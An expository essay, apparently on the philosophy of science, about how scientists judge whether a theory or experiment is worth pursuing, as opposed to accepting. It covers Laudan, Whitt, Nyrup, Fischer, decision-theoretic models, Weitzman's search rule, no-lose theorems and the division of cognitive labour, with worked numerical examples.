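Astronomers' beliefs still affected which theories they thought promising. Lichtenstein grants that someone confident that the Earth is at the centre would probably have seen more promise in an Earth-centred system. Brahe had physical and religious objections to a moving Earth, so his choice of what to work on does not show that he was thinking mainly about promise. That reading fits Copernicus better, since he began work before he had a system to compare with Ptolemy's.

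Laudan thought it was reasonable for early Copernicans to work on the theory but unreasonable for them to accept it. He said the same about Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s. The historian Robert Westman objected that Laudan would have to rate the Jesuits who rejected Copernicus more highly than the people who accepted him. Laudan replied that he probably would, and saw nothing wrong with it. The evidence for a Sun-centred system improved greatly later, but sixteenth-century astronomers could not have used it.

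### Whether pursuit has weaker standards

Laudan called the rationality of pursuit "weaker" than that of acceptance. He said he drew the distinction so that scientists could develop new theories without lowering the standards for accepting them.

A theory can meet the standards for acceptance without deserving further work. Hilbert's theorem met the highest standards of proof, but mathematicians thought it left them little to do. The standards for pursuit therefore cannot just be weaker versions of the standards for acceptance, since every accepted theory would then deserve further work.

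Lowering the standard of evidence would not solve the problem of innovation either. Scientists would be allowed to work on a new theory, but the established theory would still have more evidence, so they would never have a reason to choose the new one. Fischer therefore argues that pursuit needs its own criteria, which can rank a theory with less evidence higher. Laudan's rate of progress, whatever its faults, is one such criterion, since it can rank a theory that has solved 10 problems above one that has solved 200.

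Duerr and Fischer find that the standards for pursuing a theory are lower in some respects than those for accepting it, and higher in others. Scientists may take up an idea because of an analogy or a rule of thumb that would be a poor reason to believe it, and may do so before there is any evidence for it. But they expect the idea to be fruitful, which they need not expect of a theory they merely accept. They also have to be more selective, because a chemist can accept a hundred theories without much effort but may have time to work seriously on only two.

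### Working on two incompatible theories

In *Progress and Its Problems*, Laudan observed that a scientist can work alternately in two research traditions that contradict each other. No one could consistently accept both, because at least one must be false. But a doctor in 1985 could consistently say that the acid and bacterial theories of ulcers were both worth investigating, even if they could not both be true.

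She might even need to work on both theories to choose between them. To design an experiment that separates them, she has to find a prediction on which they differ. The bacterial theory predicts that a course of antibiotics will stop many ulcers from coming back, and the acid theory gives no reason to expect this. She can find this difference only by working out the consequences of each theory separately. If she used both as premises in the same argument, she could derive any conclusion, since in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction.

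Šešelja and colleagues point out that people can judge a theory worth pursuing because it passes some threshold, without ranking it above its rivals. Any number of theories can pass, including ones that contradict each other, but a scientist may have time for only one. Šešelja and Straßer therefore distinguish judging that a theory deserves somebody's work from deciding to work on it oneself. They argue that Kuhn neglected the judgement because he was mainly concerned with the decision. For example, two doctors could agree that the acid and bacterial theories of ulcers both deserved work, and one could study acid while the other studied bacteria because she had a microbiology laboratory nearby.

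## Signs that an undeveloped idea is promising

When Marshall and Warren took up the bacterial theory of ulcers, it had solved hardly any problems, so its rate of progress, Laudan's criterion, could not have been a reason to pursue it. Scientists in this position need signs of promise that they can recognise before a theory has a record of solving problems. Whitt (1992) observed in *Indices of Theory Promise* that scientists often appeal to promise when choosing what to work on, but that philosophers had said little about how to assess it.

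### Track records and analogies

Whitt looked for signs of promise both in a theory's past performance and in the theory as it stands. Fischer explains that Whitt's two signs from past performance were conceptual viability and empirical fertility.

A theory has conceptual viability if scientists have refined its concepts by using them in research. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (Whitt, 1988) describes three ways of doing this: sharpening a concept, borrowing concepts from another field, and bringing more kinds of evidence under one explanation. For example, chemists sharpened Dalton's concepts when they distinguished atoms from molecules and realised that the particles of oxygen gas are pairs of atoms.

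A theory has empirical fertility if scientists have made its answers more accurate, solved more problems with it, or extended it to new subjects without ad hoc hypotheses, which are assumptions added only to rescue a theory from failure. This is more informative than Laudan's count of solved problems. Suppose scientists have solved five new problems with each of two theories, but one theory needed a special assumption every time. That theory will probably need another for the sixth. But both of Whitt's historical signs require a track record, so they cannot help judge a new theory.

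For new theories, Whitt turned to analogies and experimental strategies. An analogy, in her sense, maps the relations in a familiar system onto the system under study. Ernest Rutherford, for example, compared the atom to the Solar System, with a heavy nucleus as the Sun and light electrons as the planets. Whitt thought an analogy is most useful when scientists understand the familiar system well, have good evidence for their theory of it, and can say exactly which parts correspond. Some of the similarities must also be unexplored, so that scientists still have something to learn from them.

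Rutherford's analogy met all these conditions, and it saved physicists a great deal of work. Electrical attraction, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance, so they could reuse the mathematics of orbits. A planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to go round it, and the same would hold for an electron orbiting a nucleus. Fischer reports that Nyrup considers analogies valuable because researchers who know how to work with a model in one field can apply that skill in another with little effort.

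None of Whitt's conditions guarantees that the analogy is correct. According to the physics of Rutherford's day, an orbiting electron, unlike a planet, would lose energy as light and fall into the nucleus in less than a billionth of a second. But the analogy gave physicists a definite problem to solve. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons could occupy only certain orbits, and could then account for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off.

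Experimental strategies include the extra assumptions that make a theory testable, such as Dalton's assumption that atoms combine in the simplest possible way. Whitt held that such a strategy is more promising if more varied evidence supports it, and that a powerful new instrument or procedure adds to a theory's promise. Fischer objects that she doesn't say what makes an assumption fruitful or an instrument powerful, and he finds signs like these too abstract to guide decisions. If one theory has a good analogy and its rival has a new instrument, Whitt's list does not help a scientist choose between them.

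### Potential coherence and continental drift

In 2014 Šešelja and Straßer tried to derive the signs of promise from a general account of good reasons. As Fischer describes their account, a theory is justified to the extent that it is coherent, meaning that its claims are consistent, are connected by many inferences, and explain a lot. Scientists should accept a theory for the coherence it already has, and pursue it for the coherence it could have after more work. Šešelja and Straßer compare a new theory to a painter's sketch, which cannot compete with finished paintings but may show that the finished work will be as good as they are.

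Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small freshwater reptile, are found only in South America and southern Africa. Rock formations on one coast of the Atlantic continue on the other, and the coastlines roughly fit together. Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. They needed a new bridge for each pair of continents, and the bridges did not explain why the coastlines fit.

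Wegener's theory of continental drift could explain a range of observations with one claim, that the continents move. Fischer, drawing on a study by Šešelja and Weber, counts this as potential explanatory power and a high degree of unification. The theory was also connected to work in physics and seismology, so progress in those fields could have helped it.

But nobody knew of a force strong enough to push continents through the ocean floor, and physicists calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Because his theory conflicted with the physics of the time, a scientist who looked only at coherence might have dropped it. Šešelja and Straßer therefore added a requirement they called programmatic character. The theory must belong to a framework of ideas and methods that lets researchers keep working despite the problems and try systematically to solve them. Šešelja and colleagues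 write that we look at what a theory fails to explain when deciding whether to accept it, but at its programmatic character when deciding whether to pursue it. Wegener's theory had this character because geologists could compare more rocks across the Atlantic while others looked for a better force. In the late 1920s Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the continents might carry them.

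Fischer points out that programmatic character has no counterpart in the theory of justification that Šešelja and Straßer started from, so the signs of promise no longer have a single source. He also worries that programmatic character conflicts with coherence, since scientists have less room to change one claim in a theory if all its claims are tightly connected. The later history of continental drift supports this worry. Geologists kept Wegener's claim that the continents move but abandoned his idea that they plough through the ocean floor, which they could do only because the two claims were separable.

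Ideas can also make each other more coherent with little outside support. Many particle physicists have relied on the naturalness principle, roughly the idea that the constants in a fundamental theory should not need extremely precise adjustment. Supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a partner, would explain why the mass of the Higgs boson seems to need such adjustment. The principle made supersymmetry look promising, and supersymmetry in turn made the principle look more useful. Critics suspect that each was supported largely by the other, because the principle is poorly justified and experiments have repeatedly failed to find the partner particles. Fischer concludes that potential coherence alone cannot settle this dispute.

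Some research is worthwhile even though it will never lead to a coherent account of the world. Duerr and Fischer cite toy models, such as Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, as an example. Researchers know these models grossly distort reality but still learn from them.

### A good explanation as a reason to test

Continental drift was attractive because it would explain so much if it were true. Supporters of inference to the best explanation think such explanatory power is also a reason to believe a hypothesis. In *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, Nyrup argues that it is primarily a reason to test one.

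The "best" explanation can mean the one most likely to be true, or the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. A vast conspiracy might explain everything that went wrong in a politician's career, but that does not make it likely. The difficulty is to say why a hypothesis should be more likely to be true because it would be a better explanation if it were. The philosopher Peter Lipton called this Voltaire's Objection, after the writer who mocked the belief that we live in the best of all possible worlds.

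Nyrup avoids this question by considering what scientists want to learn. They want truths that help them understand things, not just any truths, such as the colours of the objects on their desks. Learning that a very explanatory hypothesis is true is therefore more valuable than learning that a less explanatory rival is true. If the two are equally probable, require the same resources to test, and are alike in every other relevant way, scientists should test the more explanatory one.

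Researchers choosing between untested hypotheses are like treasure hunters who can explore only one of two caves. Suppose each cave has a 10 per cent chance of containing the treasure, which would be 1,000 coins in the large cave or 500 in the small one. The hunters can expect an average of 100 coins from the large cave and 50 from the small one. They should therefore explore the large cave, even though its size does not make it more likely to contain the treasure. If the small cave were more than twice as likely to contain it, they should explore that one instead.

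Nyrup's conclusion holds only if everything else is equal. Extending a hypothesis to explain more facts may make it less probable, which can cancel the gain.

A critic might reply that a hypothesis must be at least slightly plausible to deserve a test. Explanatory power would then give a reason to test a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more plausible, and Voltaire's Objection returns. Nyrup answers that even if some plausibility is necessary, it is not enough, and scientists can have other reasons to test a hypothesis. If everyone had thought a claim too obvious to check, discovering grounds for doubt may even give scientists more reason to test it.

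Parity violation fits his account fairly well. Physicists had mentioned the possibility earlier without arousing much interest. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang proposed it to explain the puzzling particle decays, and experimenters were eager to test it even though it seemed unlikely. Richard Feynman bet 50 dollars to 1 that the experiments would not show it, which made sense only if he put the probability below about 2 per cent. But Lee and Yang had also suggested specific experiments, so some of the new interest may have come from having experiments to run rather than from the explanation.

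Defenders of inference to the best explanation can accept Nyrup's argument about testing and still object that it leaves out why we should believe a theory. Tests never eliminate every rival to an accepted theory, including one that predicts aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Passengers need a reason to believe the accepted theory, not just a reason to test it. Defenders would say that the accepted theory explains flight better than its rivals, and that this is a reason to believe it. They often add that scientists have reasoned this way with great success. Critics respond that this defence is circular, because it infers that the method is reliable on the grounds that reliability would best explain the success.

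I don't think Nyrup's argument depends on who is right in this dispute, because it requires only that understanding is worth having. If the defenders are right, scientists have two reasons to test a good explanation early, because it is more valuable and more likely to be true.

### The scientist and the sandwich shop

Fleisher calls this kind of consideration an inquisitive reason, meaning a reason that concerns promoting successful inquiry, whether or not it is evidence for a theory. An analogy may suggest a useful experiment even if the result goes against the theory. Likewise, testability helps scientists find out whether a theory is true, although it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

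Fleisher holds that some considerations that promote inquiry are too weak to count as inquisitive reasons. In an example of Fleisher's that Fischer discusses, a scientist called Sammy has to choose between two labs that work on different but equally viable theories. Lab A is closer to a sandwich shop, and Sammy is more productive when she eats sandwiches, so she would probably contribute more to knowledge there. Fleisher still denies that the shop gives her an inquisitive reason to choose lab A. She would never finish deliberating if she took into account every reason this weak, and she would probably give this one too much weight if she considered it alone.

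Fischer notes that this answer makes the difference a matter of degree. If lab B were so remote that its researchers lost hours every day looking for food, the reason would no longer be weak, and by Fleisher's argument it should count. Fischer accepts this but finds it odd to say that the theory studied at lab A would then deserve more work, because closing the shop would not make the theory any less interesting. He therefore distinguishes a promising theory from a promising place to work on it.

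This distinction seems more useful to me than Fleisher's appeal to weakness. Sammy is deciding where to work, and since the theories are equally viable, even a weak reason like the sandwich shop can break the tie. A funder deciding which theory deserves support should ignore the shop, because another scientist could study the same theory somewhere else. A theory is harder to separate from its surroundings when only one laboratory has the equipment to test it.

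### Weighing the virtues

Duerr and Fischer propose judging an idea by the theoretical virtues it is likely to have after more work. Some virtues indicate benefits, such as accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. Others indicate that the idea will take less effort to pursue. A simple theory is easier to work with, and one that resembles familiar theories lets researchers reuse what they know. Duerr and Fischer suggest estimating how likely an idea is to have each virtue, and then weighing the benefits against the effort.

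Kuhn had already suggested choosing theories by their virtues. In a book reviewed by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Chris Haufe complains that Kuhn's only reason for treating these virtues as a sign of future success is that the scientific community rewards theories that have them. By the same reasoning, hilarity would be a sign of promise if the community rewarded hilarious theories. Duerr and Fischer give better reasons, which don't depend on what gets rewarded. Explanation is one of the things scientists want from a theory, and simplicity makes a theory easier to develop. But this does not show that a theory that looks virtuous early on will still look virtuous later.

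On this view, the judge should be an expert who is honest, impartial and interested only in the aims of science. Nobody fully meets this standard, so we should take real judges more seriously the closer they come to it. A judge must also have a settled ranking of the virtues that fits both the past theories the judge most admires and the judge's general views about science. If these conflict, the judge adjusts one or another until all three agree, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium.

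Duerr and Fischer do not expect anyone to calculate with these rankings, but a numerical example shows how much the rankings constrain a decision. Suppose a judge scores theories out of ten for scope and simplicity.

| Theory | Scope | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| An admired past theory | 8 | 4 |
| Its defeated rival | 5 | 9 |
| New idea A | 9 | 3 |
| New idea B | 6 | 7 |
| New idea C | 7 | 2 |
| New idea D | 5 | 6 |

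Suppose scope has weight w and simplicity has weight 1 − w. The judge prefers the admired theory to its rival, so 8w + 4(1 − w) must be greater than 5w + 9(1 − w), which means w is greater than 0.625. The judge must then prefer A to B, because A beats B whenever w is greater than about 0.57. But C beats D only if w is greater than about 0.67, so the judge could consistently prefer either. If the judge had no view about the weights, neither A nor B would rank above the other. Šešelja and colleagues point out that using several criteria often produces only a partial ranking like this.

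Judges can also disagree about the scores. An astronomer could reasonably have given the Copernican system a high score for simplicity because of how it explained the planets' backward motion, or a lower one because of its epicycles. Duerr and Fischer accept that rational judges may disagree, but they conjecture that most judges admire the same past theories and will therefore produce similar rankings. They cite Schindler's work as a sign that scientists disagree about virtues less than some philosophers have claimed.

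Even if the judges agreed, they could all be wrong, because they learn their rankings from famous successes, and forgotten failures may have had the same virtues. Duerr and Fischer think their method can contradict prevailing opinion. They cite Pitts's argument that an alternative to general relativity was more worth pursuing until the late 1910s. That conclusion depends on giving moderate weight to simplicity and agreement with existing physics, and a judge who cared less about them could consistently reject it.

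### Promising experiments

A theory's promise also depends on whether anyone can test it. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles, leaves out gravity. Fischer notes that, with current technology, physicists would need a collider about ten million kilometres in size to study collisions at energies where gravity matters. A theory about those energies could be simple and explain a great deal, but experimenters could not work on it.

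The naturalness principle was influential partly because physicists could test it. If it was right, new particles should have appeared at energies close to where the Higgs boson was found, within reach of existing or planned colliders. Physicists became much more pessimistic when the particles did not appear. Fischer also cites King's argument that the demand for testable models has pushed particle physicists away from simple, general theories and towards narrow, complicated ones. If King is right, anyone who values testability may have to give up other virtues to get it.

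Researchers who have chosen a good theoretical question must still choose which experiment to do. Fischer (2025) explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that there are usually several ways to address the same question, and that one facility may be worth building because it can address many questions. Experiments also raise new questions. For example, physicists know very little about dark matter, so when they search for it at the Large Hadron Collider, they ask what properties it would need for the collider to detect it.

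Fischer therefore looks for virtues in experiments themselves, such as a clear signal. Suppose physicists expect a new particle to produce 10 events a day, on top of a background of 100 a day from other sources. After t days they have about 10t extra events, while random variation in the background is typically about √(100t). Particle physicists usually claim a discovery when the excess is at least five times this variation, which takes about 25 days in this case. If they cut the background to 25 events a day, they need only about six days.

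Researchers also learn more from an experiment that is precise and direct, since a result that depends on several doubtful assumptions is worth less. A broadly sensitive experiment can detect many different conditions, including ones that nobody was looking for. In 1967 astronomers at Cambridge discovered pulsars, stars that appear to flash at regular intervals, because their radio telescope had unusually fast recorders. Researchers can also check a broadly sensitive instrument on something familiar before they rely on it to study something new.

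A simple design keeps an experiment's costs down. Physicists can test the Standard Model very precisely by measuring the magnetism of an electron in a Penning trap, a device that confines charged particles with electric and magnetic fields. Fischer quotes Huggett and Schneider, who describe the equipment as "the size of a small car, not of a small country". One scientist can understand the whole apparatus, which no single person can do with the Large Hadron Collider.

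Experimenters can also save money by building on what they already know. The engineer Stephen Myers compares two colliders that started operating in 1989. The Stanford Linear Collider was the first of its kind and took a long time to reach a useful rate of collisions. Its European competitor was much larger but used a familiar circular design, and soon overtook it. This comparison is limited evidence because it covers only two machines, and Myers had a reason to emphasise it because he was arguing for another circular collider.

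These virtues often conflict. Reducing the background usually makes an experiment more complicated and expensive. The muon experiment at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, more precisely than ever before, but it could not do anything else. Fischer thinks the right balance depends on the experiment's purpose. Someone testing a specific hypothesis needs a clear and precise result, while someone exploring a new subject may give up some precision for broad sensitivity and equipment that is easy to modify.

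The virtues are most useful for comparing experiments that address the same question. If a Penning trap and a collider compete for the same money, the funder has to estimate how much physicists would learn from precise measurements at low energies and from collisions at high ones, and not just choose the trap because it is simpler. Fischer suspects that there may be no meaningful way to compare how much experiments in widely different fields would add to knowledge.

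## Calculating the expected gain of a pursuit

To choose between a precise measurement and a new collider, a funder has to estimate what physicists could learn from each and how likely they are to learn it. Using decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, the funder can multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. If the values measure gains in knowledge, the total is the expected epistemic gain.

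### Accepting, rejecting and staying agnostic

Scientists who test a hypothesis may find strong enough evidence to accept it, strong enough evidence to reject it, or neither, in which case they stay agnostic. Nyrup builds his model on these three outcomes. Acceptance and rejection can each be right or wrong, which makes four results to value, and he sets the value of staying agnostic at zero to keep the model simple. The expected epistemic value of pursuing a hypothesis is then the sum of four products:

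V(accept, true) · P(accept | true) · P(true)
+ V(accept, false) · P(accept | false) · P(false)
+ V(reject, true) · P(reject | true) · P(true)
+ V(reject, false) · P(reject | false) · P(false)

P(true) is the probability of the hypothesis before the test, and P(false) is 1 − P(true). P(accept | true) is the probability that scientists who pursue the hypothesis will accept it if it is true, and the other conditional terms work the same way. Each V measures how much a result would advance the goals of science, so accepting a falsehood or rejecting a truth normally has a negative value.

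The bacterial theory of ulcers can serve as an example, with the probability of 0.15 that Fleisher thought reasonable in 1980. The other numbers here are invented.

| Result | Value | Chance of this verdict | Probability that the theory is true or false | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, and it is true | 100 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Accept, but it is false | −50 | 0.05 | 0.85 | −2.1 |
| Reject, but it is true | −20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
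| Reject, and it is false | 10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 5.1 |

The total expected value is 11.7. About three quarters of it comes from correctly accepting the theory, which has only a 9 per cent chance of happening. The total also depends heavily on how careful the test is. If a false theory had a 20 per cent chance of acceptance instead of 5 per cent, the expected value would fall to 5.3, although the theory would be just as plausible and interesting.

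Nyrup leaves out the cost of the work, anything else that scientists might discover along the way, and the effects on other projects. He doubts that anyone can usually estimate the terms more than roughly, and he does not claim that scientists would do better if they reasoned this way. The model is more useful for identifying why two scientists disagree about whether to test a theory. They may differ about the theory's plausibility, its importance or the reliability of the test, and they would need different arguments in each case.

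### Gain minus cost, and gain per unit of cost

Fischer brings in the cost. The pursuitworthiness of a research project R is

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

where EEG(R) is the expected epistemic gain and C(R) is the cost. For an experiment, the expected gain is

EEG = p(O₁) · EG(O₁) + p(O₂) · EG(O₂) + …

O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, of which exactly one will happen. EG(O₁) is the epistemic gain from the first outcome, meaning whatever it adds to knowledge or to the ability to acquire knowledge. The probability p(O₁) assumes that someone performs the experiment. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that a new particle exists, and a 40 per cent chance that the experiment would detect it if it did, the probability of a discovery is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Costs include money, effort, moral costs and the harm that a delay can do, as when patients wait longer for a drug.

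Subtracting a project's cost from its expected gain can rank projects differently from dividing the gain by the cost. Suppose one project has an expected gain of 10 and a cost of 8, and another has an expected gain of 4 and a cost of 2. The difference is 2 for both, so they tie on Fischer's formula. But the first returns 1.25 units of expected gain per unit of cost, and the second returns 2. With a budget of 8, a funder could expect to gain 10 from one project of the first kind or 16 from four of the second.

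A funder can use the difference to judge whether a project is worth more than it costs, and the ratio to decide which projects to pay for first from a fixed budget, provided that there are enough small projects to use up the money. If there were only one project of the second kind, a funder who started with the highest ratio would gain 4 and have 6 left over, too little to pay for the larger project. Funding only the larger project would have gained 10. Funders with a few large projects to choose from therefore have to compare whole combinations of projects.

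Gain minus cost and gain per unit of cost rank projects the same way once the cost includes what the money could have achieved elsewhere. If the budget could fund small projects that return 2 units of gain per unit of cost, spending 8 on a large project that returns 10 means giving up a gain of 16. The large project then falls short by 6, while a small project breaks even. Peirce's economic urgency is the ratio of gain to cost for the next small piece of work.

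Duerr and Fischer say that one project deserves pursuit over another if its trade-off between gain and cost is more favourable, which is compatible with either measure. The two measures rank a pair of projects the same way when the projects have the same cost or the same expected gain. More often, both gain and cost differ, and the measures can then rank the projects differently.

### Tests that could change a decision

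Results can also be valuable because people use them to make decisions. The value of information is the expected value of the best decision someone could make after seeing a result, minus the value of the best decision they could make without it.

A doctor has a patient with an ulcer, and there is an 80 per cent chance that bacteria caused it. Antibiotics are worth 10 to the patient if bacteria are the cause and −2 if they are not, because of the side effects. A drug that reduces acid is worth 4 either way. Without a test, the doctor should prescribe antibiotics, which have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6. With a perfect test, the doctor could prescribe antibiotics if bacteria are the cause and the acid drug if they are not, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The perfect test is therefore worth 1.2, and no other test for bacteria can be worth more to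 this decision.

A test that detects the bacteria 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time is worth 0.6. A poorer test, with rates of 60 and 40 per cent, is worth nothing, because a test has practical value only if its result could change a decision. A negative result would lower the probability of bacteria from 80 to about 73 per cent, but antibiotics are the better choice whenever that probability is above 50 per cent, so the doctor would prescribe them whatever the result.

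Pilot studies, which try out the methods of a larger study on a small scale, are valuable for the same reason. Fischer notes that they help scientists estimate the gains and costs of the full study. If the full study would cost 10 and gain 30, but its method has only a 25 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 7.5, less than the cost, so the study is not worth starting. Suppose a pilot study costing 1 would reveal whether the method works. Three times out of four, the scientists would stop after spending 1. Otherwise they would go on to gain 30 at a further cost of 10. Their average net gain would be 0.25 × 20 − 1, or 4.

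The results of pure research often don't inform any practical decision, and Nyrup's model counts correct acceptance as a gain in its own right. But the model still assigns zero value to a test too weak to make anyone accept or reject a hypothesis. This undervalues the test if scientists still have to decide what to test next. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 10 to 50 per cent leaves them agnostic, but it may be a good reason to test that hypothesis before all the others.

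### Weitzman's rule

Researchers often have several uncertain options of which only one will be of use, such as rival ways of making the same product. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) works out the best order in which to investigate them. In its model, each option is a closed box that contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far.

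Weitzman gave each box an index, which he called its reservation price. It is the size of a prize already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping that prize and paying to open the box. Say that a box contains a prize V with probability p, and otherwise nothing, and costs c to open. A searcher who already holds a prize z pays c for a chance p of improving it by V − z. She is indifferent when c = p(V − z), which gives

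z = V − c/p

The searcher should next open the closed box with the highest index, and stop when the best prize found so far exceeds the index of every closed box. Each box's index can be calculated without information about the other boxes.

If finding the cause of the damp ceiling is worth 100 hours of work to the householder, the indexes are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Cost of test | Index |
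|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking pipe | 0.2 | 1 | 95.0 |
| Condensation | 0.3 | 2 | 93.3 |
| Leaking roof | 0.5 | 10 | 80.0 |

This is the same order she got by dividing probability by cost. The two rules always agree when the prizes are equal, because the index is then highest where c/p is lowest. The size of the prize affects when to stop. If finding the cause were worth only 15 hours, the roof's index would be −5, and under the rule she would not call the roofer. But Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and here ruling out the pipe and condensation would make a leaking roof more probable.

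The rule's results are more surprising when the payoffs differ. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies for making the same product, but would use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one year, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and an 80 per cent chance of saving nothing. Interest is 10 per cent a year (Weitzman writes of periods instead of years). Developing alpha alone has an expected net present value of 55.5, compared with 19.7 for omega alone. Alpha is also cheaper, quicker and safer, and has the higher expected saving.

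Yet the company should develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. If the company starts with alpha, it will still want to try omega after a saving of 55, but not after a saving of 100. The index is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Weitzman's general lesson is that people should investigate long shots with large prizes early, even if they will probably end up using something else.

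But the example supports this lesson only modestly. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9, a difference of less than 1 per cent. The company would lose far more by leaving out alpha than by developing the two in the wrong order.

Weitzman listed many unrealistic assumptions in his model. The searcher cannot open two boxes at once, for example, or abandon a box halfway when it starts to look bad, as scientists can after a pilot study. The searcher also has to open a box before taking what is in it, whereas a householder can replace an old pipe without first checking whether it leaks. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the best order and the best time to stop can change if the searcher may take an unopened box.

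The assumption that only the best prize counts suits rival explanations of a single fact but not unrelated discoveries, since scientists can keep all of those. If a laboratory could make ten unrelated discoveries, each with an independent prize, it should pursue every one whose expected gain exceeds its cost. If it can afford them all and delay does no harm, the order does not matter.

### An experiment expected to pay either way

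Physicists expected to learn something important from the search for the Higgs boson whether or not they found it. The boson is part of the mechanism that gives mass to the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Theorists proposed the mechanism in the 1960s but could not predict the Higgs boson's mass, and before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, physicists disagreed about whether they would find the boson there.

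Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains why physicists expected to gain from the search for the Higgs boson whether or not they found it. In a theory without the Higgs boson, the probability that colliding W bosons scatter keeps rising with the energy of the collision. At a high enough energy it would exceed 1, which is impossible. Contributions from the Higgs boson cancel the rise. In 1977 Lee, Quigg and Thacker used this argument to put the energy limit of the theory without a Higgs boson at about 1 teraelectronvolt, roughly a thousand times the energy in the mass of a proton. Experiments that reached this limit would find either the Higgs boson or something else new that kept the probabilities below 1. The physicist Sally Dawson recalled the conviction in the 1980s that the planned colliders "had to find something".

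Physicists call such an argument a no-lose theorem. It makes the expected gain depend much less on the probability of the hoped-for result. Suppose finding the Higgs boson is worth 100 and excluding it is worth 80. An optimist who gives it a 90 per cent chance calculates an expected gain of 98, and a pessimist who gives it 30 per cent calculates 86. If excluding it were worth only 5, they would get 90.5 and 33.5, and would probably disagree about whether to build the collider. Fischer suggests that a no-lose theorem can help large groups of physicists with different expectations agree on an experiment.

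Fischer sets three conditions for such a guarantee. First, physicists must be able to carry out the experiment with reasonable effort, and must define its success by something like the energy and number of collisions, because defining it by a discovery would make the guarantee circular. Second, the theory behind the guarantee must be plausible. Third, every possible outcome must matter. Scientists can learn something from almost any failure, but the lesson may be too minor to justify an experiment. For example, when neutrinos in the OPERA experiment seemed to travel faster than light, physicists learned that a detector was badly connected.

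The case for finding supersymmetric particles at the same collider was weaker on two of these counts. It relied on the naturalness principle, which is much less secure than the rule that probabilities cannot exceed 1, and physicists adjusted the principle several times as the particles failed to appear. Finding nothing also ruled out only some versions of supersymmetry, although many physicists had hoped to confirm or reject the whole programme.

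According to *BSM Lessons from the SM Higgs* (2015), physicists could not formulate any more no-lose theorems after the discovery of the Higgs boson, and for the first time in fifty years had no guarantee of new physics. Fischer does mention a 2022 attempt to construct one for a future muon collider. The philosopher Michela Massimi has defended another proposed machine, the Future Circular Collider, on the grounds that physics often progresses by excluding possibilities. Fischer agrees that excluding possibilities is valuable, but only if they were plausible to begin with, which a no-lose theorem is supposed to establish.

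A guaranteed gain is not always worth choosing. If one experiment is certain to gain 50, and another at the same cost has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise gains nothing, the second has the higher expected gain, at 60. A funder who can pay for dozens of experiments can choose by expected gain, but one who can pay for only a single collider in a generation may prefer the certainty. Fischer also warns against requiring no-lose theorems, because they need a strong background theory, which exploratory experiments often lack.

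### Ten researchers and two approaches

So far the calculation has treated each project as if one decision-maker controlled it. But in a scientific community many people decide for themselves, and the value of one person's work depends on what the others are doing. The philosopher Philip Kitcher examined this problem in a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, and Michael Strevens took it up again in 2003.

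Ten researchers can work on either of two rival approaches to a problem. The first has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second 30 per cent. They cannot both be right, and there is a 10 per cent chance that neither is. Each researcher working on the right approach has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving the problem, so n researchers all fail with probability 0.7ⁿ. If n work on the first approach and m on the second, the chance that somebody succeeds is

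0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.3(1 − 0.7ᵐ)

| Researchers on the first approach | Researchers on the second | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 |

If all ten researchers chose the first approach because it is the likelier one, the community would have a 58 per cent chance of success. The tenth researcher would add less than one percentage point to that chance, but would add nine points as the only one on the second approach. The best division is six researchers on the first approach and four on the second. Similarly, it was best for some research groups to study bacteria while most studied acid.

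Researchers who wanted only the credit for solving the problem would come closer to the best division than researchers who all backed the likelier approach. With six researchers on the first approach and four on the second, and an equal chance of credit for everyone on the same approach, each of the six can expect about 0.088 of a prize and each of the four only 0.057. Two of the four would gain by moving. At eight and two, nobody gains by moving, and the community has a 72 per cent chance of success. Kitcher argued similarly in 1990 that a community of scientists with some less than noble motives may divide its work better than one of pure truth-seekers. Strevens argued that the custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer helps produce a good division.

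Rewarding researchers according to how much each one's presence raises the overall chance of success would do better still in this example, because a split of six and four would then be stable. The sixth researcher on the first approach adds 3.0 percentage points but would add only 2.2 as the fifth on the second, and the fourth researcher on the second adds 3.1 points but would add only 2.1 by moving to the first. These contributions would be hard to measure in practice, however, because they depend on what would have happened without each researcher.

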